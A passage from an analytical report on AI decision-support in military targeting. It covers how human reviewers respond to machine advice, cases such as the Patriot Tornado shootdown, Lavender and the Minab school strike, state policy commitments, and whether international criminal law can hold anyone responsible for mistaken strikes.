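Someone still has to act on the warnings. If CNN's sources are right, Central Command already had warnings that its intelligence on Iran was out of date, and its commanders went ahead because they wanted targets quickly. A better program would have given them a more specific warning, perhaps with a photograph of the playground, which would have been harder to dismiss than a notice about old data. But it would not have given them more time or required them to stop.

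## What human review has to contain, and how reviewers perform

Human review means that a person examines an identification and has the power to reject it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, points out that people often treat errors in decision-support software as non-critical because they presume a human will correct them. This is reasonable only if the reviewer can find the errors.

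To find mistakes, a reviewer needs time to open the file and think about it. They need evidence that does not come from the machine, so that they do not repeat its mistake. They need to know the area, the type of target and the software's usual mistakes. They also need the authority to say no without being penalized for it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out similar requirements for overseeing AI in general. Overseers must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it, and the organisation must give them time, resources and clear duties. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a signature on a form is weak evidence that oversight worked. Gaube and colleagues see only an illusion of control where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and the last human in the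 chain may then take the blame.

In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say people should keep the authority to question or override a targeting recommendation even when time is short. Formal authority may not be enough. An officer who rejects a real missile launcher may have to explain the attack that follows, while one who approves a harmless lorry as a target may never learn of the mistake. Unless commanders correct this imbalance, reviewers will lean towards approval.

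### One target, a list or the rules

When officials say that a human approved a strike, they may mean that an officer examined the identification of that particular target, that an officer approved a list that included it, or that a commander approved the rules the system used to choose it. Such a rule might set the score at which software flags a vehicle, or the speed and angle at which it treats an aircraft as a missile.

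Only someone who examines the individual case can notice that a particular building has a playground. Approving a whole list is much quicker than examining each case, and officers may combine it with a spot check. If 10 of the 1,000 entries on a list are wrong and an officer checks 20 at random, there is an 82 per cent chance that all 20 are sound. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one of the ten errors, the officer would have to check about 260 entries, and most of the other errors would still be on the list. A spot check gives a good estimate of a list's quality, but it does not verify the entries that nobody opened, and the legal duty to verify applies to every target that forces attack.

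People who set rules can spend weeks on them, using test data and legal advice, and a good rule improves thousands of later decisions. But they never see the objects to which the software will apply the rule. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. They add compliance staff, who enforce regulations and contracts. They think effective oversight often needs all three, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss a pattern, while a developer who sees only averages will miss a single case like the playground.

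### What a reviewer adds to the software

In the previous section's invented example, software examined 10,000 objects and flagged 585, of which 90 were real threats. Suppose a person reviews all 585 flags. An independent reviewer, who has separate evidence, keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the false ones. An anchored reviewer, who starts from the machine's answer and adjusts it too little, also keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags but keeps 80 per cent of the false ones.

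| | Correct flags kept | False flags kept | Share of kept flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Anchored reviewer | 85.5 | 396 | 18% |
| Independent reviewer | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |

The ratio of correct to false flags shows why the results differ so much. If a reviewer keeps a share *t* of the correct flags and a share *f* of the false ones, then

ratio after review = ratio before review × (*t* / *f*).

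The independent reviewer multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The anchored reviewer multiplies it by only about 1.19, so an organisation could have people review every flag and gain almost nothing. It might not notice, because both reviewers reject the same four or five real threats and the anchored one is probably faster.

Even after independent review, more than half of the remaining flags are false, so nobody should attack based on that review alone. A second reviewer with separate, equally good evidence would multiply the ratio of correct to false flags by 4.75 again, raising the share of correct flags to about 80 per cent. A second reviewer who reads the same sources and can see that a colleague has already approved the target would add much less, as the reviews before the Minab strike suggest.

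Independent review takes time. A single officer approving all 1,000 targets from the first day of the war with Iran within that day would have had about 86 seconds for each. Nobody actually worked to that figure, since staff had prepared many of the targets earlier and several teams could work in parallel. But the time each check takes determines how many reviewers a campaign needs. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 42 qualified people. A force with ten such people can check about 240 targets in a shift. If it has more targets than that, it must attack fewer of them, start checking earlier or check less.

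### How people respond to advice from a machine

Experiments are needed to tell whether real reviewers behave more like the independent reviewer or the anchored one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Two influential studies from 2024 tested how people respond to advice from machines. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with the least tended slightly towards aversion. Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone task in which participants saw a rapid series of images of enemies and civilians, then classified one from memory. A robot or computer then offered advice that was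 in fact random. When the advice contradicted their answer, most participants changed it, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent.

Neither study tested a military sample. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

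Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

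In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and members of the public in 9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, possibly because of their military education.

The percentages understate how often both groups followed wrong advice when they received it, because they are calculated from all easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was wrong in only about half of those. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 per cent chance, according to the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The cadets therefore still made the mistake about half as often as the public.

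The 45 per cent figure for rejected advice is probably too high. The advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 trials of this kind, and Kahn and colleagues counted 229 of those as rejections. That would mean the cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The count more likely includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the machine from cadets' confidence in their first answers.

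The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or artificial made almost no difference. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The label was unrelated to the quality of the advice in the experiment, so the cadets gained nothing by heeding it, but in a headquarters its accuracy would matter a great deal.

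The contrast with Holbrook's participants is consistent with the requirement for independent evidence. People in the drone task had only a fading memory to check the machine's answer against, while people in the aircraft task had a guide to the shapes and mostly kept to their own view. However, this comparison is between two separate studies, whose tasks and participants also differed in other ways.

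The cadets' result may not apply directly to a targeting cell. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the study did not test whether training caused the difference. Members of the public were right only 52 per cent of the time during practice, so many had no firm view to defend. The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas an officer may see a system perform well for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy, so a better classifier's remaining errors can be harder to catch.

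The experiment also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Central Command's staff apparently made an error of omission when they expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

### The Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado GR4A that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot used rule-based automation and no machine learning, but the battery's crew, like a reviewer, had to decide whether to believe a computer's classification of an object. The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in May 2004.

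The battery's task that night was to watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the crew. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic identification query, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

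The board traced the wrong classification to the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter, to match what Iraq was known to have. The board also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew relied on a neighbouring unit for contact with headquarters and did not have the full picture of the airspace.

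Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little time, hardly any independent evidence and the wrong training. If the computer had been right, they could have died by holding fire. Blaming them for automation bias would overlook the larger decision, which other people made when they chose the criteria before the war. Tighter criteria might have kept the false alarm off the screen, so no one would have had to correct it in a minute.

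The large number of friendly flights added to the risk. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the war and that about 60 Patriot units were deployed. The batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A Patriot also shot down a US Navy jet during the war. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

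More human control would not have prevented the opposite mistake. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. Both crews lacked a reliable way to tell when the machine was right, and a crew trained simply to distrust it might have spared the Tornado and still destroyed the airliner.

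### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of token human review concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had identified up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

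By the same account, the army first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified as members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would be wrongly identified. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without checking why the machine had chosen a name. If the report is accurate, the army checked the overall quality of a list instead of checking each person on it.

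Checking the target's sex would remove few of these errors. The reported mistakes included police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had received his old phone. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong and 10 of those 100 belong to women. Rejecting those 10 would raise the share of correct names from 90 per cent to about 91.

The Israeli military disputed the descriptions of both the system and the checks. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and called the system "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

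Later reporting has divided researchers. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Assaad and Dorsey give more credit to the critical reports. They argue that systems such as Lavender might well pass a formal legal review of new weapons, and that the problem is how forces use them, especially at such speed and scale.

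These accounts are partly compatible, since commanders could have set a low threshold and individual officers could also have hurried. The officers' testimony is evidence of what some analysts did, which may differ from what a directive to verify each target required. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open, and which sources they consulted, would settle much of the disagreement, but the Israeli military has not published any.

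If the 20-second checks did happen, commanders were largely free to make them longer, because the campaign went on for months. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,200 hours, which 40 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in less than three weeks. However, the army may not have had 40 suitable analysts to spare, and ten minutes may still be too little to establish who someone is.

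### What training and design can achieve

The cadets' results are the best evidence for human review. They were young, had never commanded troops and had seconds to answer, yet they usually resisted wrong advice when they could compare the aircraft with a guide. All West Point cadets learn the basics of AI and working with machines. If this training explains even part of their advantage over the public, armed forces could extend it cheaply to the analysts and officers who review targets. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other services next, since these groups may respond differently.

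Training can also be too general. The Patriot crew were fully trained but had not practised recognising false alarms. A better exercise would include the errors that the local system makes, such as those caused by old database entries and friendly aircraft whose transponders do not reply. It would also include cases in which the machine correctly contradicts the reviewer's instinct. Without them, the exercise would replace automation bias with undue distrust of the machine.

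Interface design can supply some of the independent evidence. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it themselves. Explanations alone are less reliable, because those that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that shows the date of the last image and links to a second source would probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph explaining the software's 85 per cent confidence score.

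In some designs, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which at least makes it possible to check later whether the machine changed anyone's mind. Reviewers may still defer to the machine, as Holbrook's participants did after answering first. People who cannot go back to the evidence have little to support their first answer.

Commanders can also measure how well review works. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and to record how many they catch. Similarly, a targeting staff could run exercises in which it adds harmless objects with convincing files to a list and counts how many each team approves. The force could then measure its own value for *f*, the share of false flags that reviewers keep, rather than assume that people catch mistakes. It could also check whether *f* rises late in a shift or when the list gets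 longer.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding levels of human oversight. At the first, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the second, the human detects and corrects wrong outputs. At the third, human and machine together do better than either alone, which requires people to correct wrong outputs without overriding correct ones. The third level seems achievable for a fixed site with months of imagery and no urgency. When an object is a minute away from a radar, good criteria and working communications will help more than a better reviewer.

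### What states have promised

States have accepted several standards for human judgement in military AI. None of the standards below specifies a minimum review time, a source the reviewer must consult, or an error rate that would make review inadequate.

| Text | Standard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (last revised 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What is appropriate; software outside weapon systems |
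| NATO principles of responsible use (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | How much judgement, and at what stage |
| Political Declaration (2023) | "Appropriate care" by personnel, and training against automation bias | What care requires in practice; any means of enforcement |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | International law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle | Any specific requirement for human review |
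| Joint statement of 42 states (2025) | "Meaningful human control" | What makes control meaningful; decision support outside autonomous weapons |

NATO's wording appears in a comparison by The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. According to the same comparison, Britain's military rules on AI use the phrase "appropriate human oversight". Officers in an allied headquarters may therefore work under differently worded national standards, and the shared word "appropriate" gives them little guidance on whether a two-minute check is enough.

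The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy began as an American initiative, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It is not legally binding, and it covers military AI in general as well as weapons. It calls on states to train people who use AI or approve its use to understand the technology's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration leaves each state to decide how much training is enough and whether the training has worked.

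The General Assembly's resolution affirmed that international law applies and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A follow-up resolution in December 2025 arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva in 2026. Both resolutions are recommendations, meant mainly to start a discussion.

The American directive has more force because it binds the Pentagon's own staff, but it is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no fixed level of human judgement suits every context. The directive requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of the weapon. A commander who sets the rules in advance might satisfy this requirement without looking at any individual target.

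The larger gap is in the scope of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that only recommends targets appears to fall outside the directive, even if officers accept nearly all of its recommendations. Those officers must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the software they rely on may not have to meet the directive's requirements for testing, senior approval and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

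In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. News outlets had not reported a new version by early December, about three months after the deadline. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but it sets no minimum requirements for reviewing a target.

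The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the new text as describing future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", replacing the current practice of humans initiating them. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person monitoring actions that AI has initiated has to notice a mistake and interrupt it, which is harder than withholding approval. The experiments on advice do not test that role.

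Written principles also need staff to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But the division that helps teams apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

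Project teams face a similar problem when they buy software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI project through the Pentagon's purchasing rules. They found that the controls for human oversight are scattered across supplementary documents, so each team has to work out what to require from a supplier. If a team forgets to ask for a display of source dates, for example, the supplier probably won't provide one.

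In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require military AI and autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select a target, so that an officer who approved or refused the target could later show what the system had used. The draft does not specify how long a review should take or what a reviewer must see.

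## Whether a person can be held responsible

The records that the Senate's draft bill would require could clear an officer as well as incriminate one, because a criminal court judges people by what they knew and intended. An officer who honestly believed a false identification may have committed no crime, and software could make such cases more common. Writers on military AI call the result an accountability gap: an attack looks like a war crime from the outside, but prosecutors have nobody to charge. Most of them have autonomous weapons in mind. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, extends the discussion to decision support. The argument has four steps:

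1. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge.
2. A person who attacks civilians because they believed a wrong identification had neither.
3. AI spreads the relevant knowledge over analysts, operators, commanders and suppliers, so that no single person knows enough to be guilty.
4. Forces that use AI may therefore kill more civilians without anyone being punishable.

International criminal law mostly supports the first two steps, apart from a dispute over recklessness. The conclusion is weaker, partly because armed forces can punish carelessness without calling it a war crime.

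### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know a circumstance, such as that a building is a school, if they are aware of it. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intentionally directing an attack at them. A mistake of fact is a defence if the person lacked the required state of mind because of it, and the statute does not say that the mistake must be reasonable.

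| State of mind | Invented example | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An officer knows a building is a school and wants to hit it | Yes |
| Knowledge | An officer wants to hit a building, does not care what it is, and knows it is a school | Yes |
| Recklessness | An officer sees a warning that the record may be wrong and approves the attack anyway | Disputed |
| Negligence | An officer never opens the page with the warning | No, except for some failures to control subordinates |
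| Reasonable mistake | Staff check every available source, and all of them indicate a barracks | No |

International courts have disagreed about recklessness. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully", the word in Additional Protocol I, includes attacking them recklessly. ICC judges took a stricter view in the Bemba case in 2009, holding that Article 30 does not cover *dolus eventualis*, a concept close to recklessness in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. Bo also reads the ICC's crimes on the conduct of hostilities as requiring direct intent, but expects courts to move towards asking which risks a person could foresee and understand. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

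The outcome of a prosecution over the attack on the Minab school could depend on this dispute. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site without adequately verifying it. Judges who followed Galić could convict someone on such facts, but those who followed Bemba would need proof that the person knew the building was a school or was practically certain of it. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, but lack of intent would not be a defence to a charge of recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC, so the court could act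 only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the US has a veto, referred the case.

The mission attributed this awareness to "the US". A state is aware of a risk in a loose sense if its databases contain warnings, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person read or heard them. CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed such warnings suggests there are possible defendants, while Bloomberg's account that reviewers stayed confident throughout does not. The mission also needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than criminal proof.

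### Heller's reply and Bo's answer

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, accepts that some attacks with autonomous weapons would go unpunished, but argues that this already happens with human soldiers. In a 2023 article that Bo quotes, he points out that a soldier who "attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that the accountability gap is a concern only if it is larger for autonomous weapons than for human soldiers, and he expects more accurate machines to make it smaller.

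Heller is right that the responsibility gap predates AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after staff mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon punished nobody, and the reports on the strike do not mention AI.

Whether AI widens the gap depends partly on how one measures it. In the earlier invented example, software halves the error rate but increases the number of strikes tenfold, so wrong strikes rise from 2 in 100 to 10 in 1,000. If half of all wrong strikes result from honest mistakes, the number that can't be punished rises from 1 to 5. The gap halves per strike but grows fivefold in total. Heller's argument works for the rate per strike, while a family in the bombed area has more reason to care about the total. The expected gain in accuracy is also unproven, and Shabibi found no sign of it in Somalia.

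Bo replies that the comparison between humans and machines is misconceived, because most armed forces combine the two and few errors can be clearly attributed to one or the other. Bo cites the "forced error", in which a person makes a mistake that earlier faults in the system had made inevitable. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado came close to this, though their software was rule-based. Bo adds that there are no good statistics on how often people misidentify targets in war, so nobody can show that machines would leave fewer mistakes unpunished.

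Bo also does not accept the existing gap in responsibility as a fact of war. The essay draws on work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The officer who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the intelligence. If software made a recommendation, each of them can blame that too.

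This is a persuasive reason to look harder at "mistakes", but punishing people for reasonable ones would make them criminals because of bad luck. Bo's suggestion about omissions is more useful. If a person's main task is to supervise a system, their wrongful conduct will usually be a failure to check or intervene. To hold careless supervisors responsible without punishing unlucky ones, a court could ask whether the person could have foreseen the danger.

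Bo acknowledges two difficulties. First, the lawyer Paola Gaeta has questioned whether an attack that results from a system's failure is legally the commander's act. This is a smaller problem for decision support, because a person still orders the attack. The second difficulty is causation, because a court may be unable to establish why an opaque model produced a wrong output, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

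### How knowledge is divided

Criminal courts do not combine what different people know. Suppose an analyst knows that a building is a school but not that it is on a strike list, while the commander knows about the strike but believes the building is a barracks. Neither is guilty of intentionally attacking a school, even though together they have all the relevant facts. Minab may have been such a case, because an analyst's note from 2019 never reached the targeting database. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Pentagon investigators were examining why nobody had updated the classification.

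In that case, two unconnected databases were enough to divide the knowledge. The claim that AI makes the problem much worse rests mainly on the opacity of machine learning. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* puts this most strongly, but it goes too far in arguing that commanders, lawyers and courts cannot know the basis for a targeting decision and that an officer who approves an AI-generated target "is not verifying anything". An officer can look at a recent photograph or ask when someone last checked the record without understanding a model's internal calculations. The argument is stronger when software combines hundreds of weak signals about a person's habits, because there may be no single fact for the officer to check.

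Vincent Boulanin, who works on AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* that the law still applies but becomes harder to use, for four reasons. States disagree about how some rules apply to autonomous systems. AI's unpredictability complicates existing disputes about responsibility. Many people take part in developing and using the systems, and AI's opacity makes it hard for investigators to trace an incident back to anyone. Boulanin thinks that digital logs could help but that their practical effects are not well understood.

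Software can also bring knowledge together. If a program had shown the approving commander a photograph of the Minab playground, the commander could not have claimed ignorance. The checking tools that Palantir built after the strike have already found some anomalies, according to a source cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If a system logs who saw which warning, prosecutors will have better evidence than a telephone call would leave. The third step of the argument is therefore true of only some systems.

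### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

International law already has doctrines for punishing people for their part in crimes that others carry out. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges adapt two of them to AI decision support.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or have them punished. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Scharf and Bazzy would treat the software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to make sure it was properly tested and updated, much as soldiers need training, and monitor it and stop it when necessary. If it contributed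 to a violation, any discipline would fall on the people responsible for it. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, since all of them influence what the system recommends.

The main objection is that command responsibility ordinarily requires a crime by a subordinate. A commander is at fault for failing to control people who were committing crimes, so if nobody committed one, there was nothing to prevent or to report to a prosecutor. Software cannot commit a crime because it has no intent, as Scharf and Bazzy accept. A crew or analyst who honestly believed the identification has not committed one either. The doctrine therefore fails in the situation the gap argument describes. Alessandra Spadaro made the point in the title of a 2023 article, "A Weapon is No Subordinate". Calling developers and procurement officers commanders is also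 a problem, because they have no power to order a crew to hold fire.

Ordinary command responsibility can still apply if a human subordinate commits a crime. For example, analysts might try to meet a quota by approving names they know belong to civilians. A commander who should have noticed and did nothing could be liable.

The second proposal adapts accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit a crime. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. Katanga had supplied weapons and support but not carried out the crimes directly. By analogy, someone who knowingly contributed to a dangerous targeting system could be an accessory to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator".

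The analogy is weak for honest mistakes. The provision the court applied covers people who contribute to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose, and they must at least know that the group intends the crime. Katanga's fighters meant to attack civilians, whereas a targeting staff that mistakes a school for a barracks does not. At one point Scharf and Bazzy would also hold responsible people who merely "should have known" that they were enabling a system without proper safeguards, a lower standard than the one the ICC applied to Katanga. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. A prosecutor could reply that this rule applies to definitions of crimes and not to forms of participation, but judges would probably still hesitate to make such a large change.

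One advantage of the proposal is that it would need no new treaty, which few governments currently want. It is also more moderate than strict liability, which some scholars have suggested for AI-related war crimes and which would let a court convict someone without proving any fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because serious crimes have traditionally required a guilty mind.

They are also right that, under ordinary fault rules, developers who never investigate how their product fails can later use their ignorance as an excuse. But a legal or contractual duty to test the product and disclose its faults would also remove that excuse, without requiring a court to label an engineer a war criminal.

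### What each person could know and control

Prosecution for a war crime is only one possible sanction, and usually the least likely. The table gives typical positions, which differ between countries and systems.

| Role | What they could know | What they controlled | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | What the image or record shows, and how old it is | The label, and sometimes where a correction goes | Retraining, reprimand, loss of security clearance, dismissal |
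| Operator of the software | Its usual errors, if trained; warnings on the screen | Settings and searches, and which results go forward | As for the analyst; court martial if a soldier neglected a duty |
| Approving commander | The plan, the timetable, and the staff's advice and warnings | Whether to attack, wait or demand another check | Reprimand, removal from command, court martial, war-crimes trial |
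| Procurement official | Test results, and checks missing from the product | The contract's requirements, and whether to accept the product | Reprimand, dismissal; prosecution for fraud or corruption |
| Developer | The product's weaknesses, but rarely the particular target | Design, warnings and updates | Dismissal; for the company, loss of contracts and government claims |

Discipline requires less proof of guilt than a war-crimes trial. American military law, for example, makes dereliction of duty an offence even if it results from simple neglect. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the building for one that the Taliban had seized. No AI involvement was reported. US Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command and letters of reprimand. It brought no criminal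 charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. Many thought the punishments far too light, but people were still held responsible for the mistake. The gap argument leaves out this kind of sanction when it concludes that nobody can be punished if there was no war crime.

Discipline is a weak form of accountability when the armed forces can choose not to use it. They disciplined no one after the Kabul strike. Four months after the Minab strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of its investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Without knowing who did what, the public cannot judge whether anyone should have been punished or whether a punishment was fair.

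Analysts are the people closest to a wrong label, but they may deserve little blame for a resulting attack. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them correctly. Whether that person should also have told the staff who ran the targeting database depends on instructions that remain secret. The managers who for years left the analyst's records unconnected to that database had more power to prevent the mistake. Operators may also deserve little blame if nobody has told them what the software fails to check.

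Commanders who approve strikes usually have the strongest combination of knowledge and control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. No commander can personally examine 1,000 targets in a few days, but a commander can order the optional check on the underlying intelligence that The Decoder describes, or postpone strikes on targets that have not been checked. A commander who lacks the time can at least tell superiors that the timetable is unsafe. If the president or a minister insists on the timetable anyway, part of the responsibility shifts to them.

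Procurement officials make their decisions long before an attack, and they may be following policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", Invezz reports. It orders officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. An official who skipped a test under such a waiver would be hard to discipline. Gaeta has suggested that the people who review new weapons for legality could be criminally responsible for a serious failure in that duty. But a program that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons shows.

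### What the suppliers accept

Palantir denies responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike and for detecting faults in it. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain and Europe, has also told the BBC that responsibility for how people use Maven's output must always remain "with the military organisation", according to MyJoyOnline. In a separate dispute over Ukrainian battlefield data, the company said "customers own and control their data" (International Business Times UK's *Tech Giant Accused of Harvesting Combat Data*).

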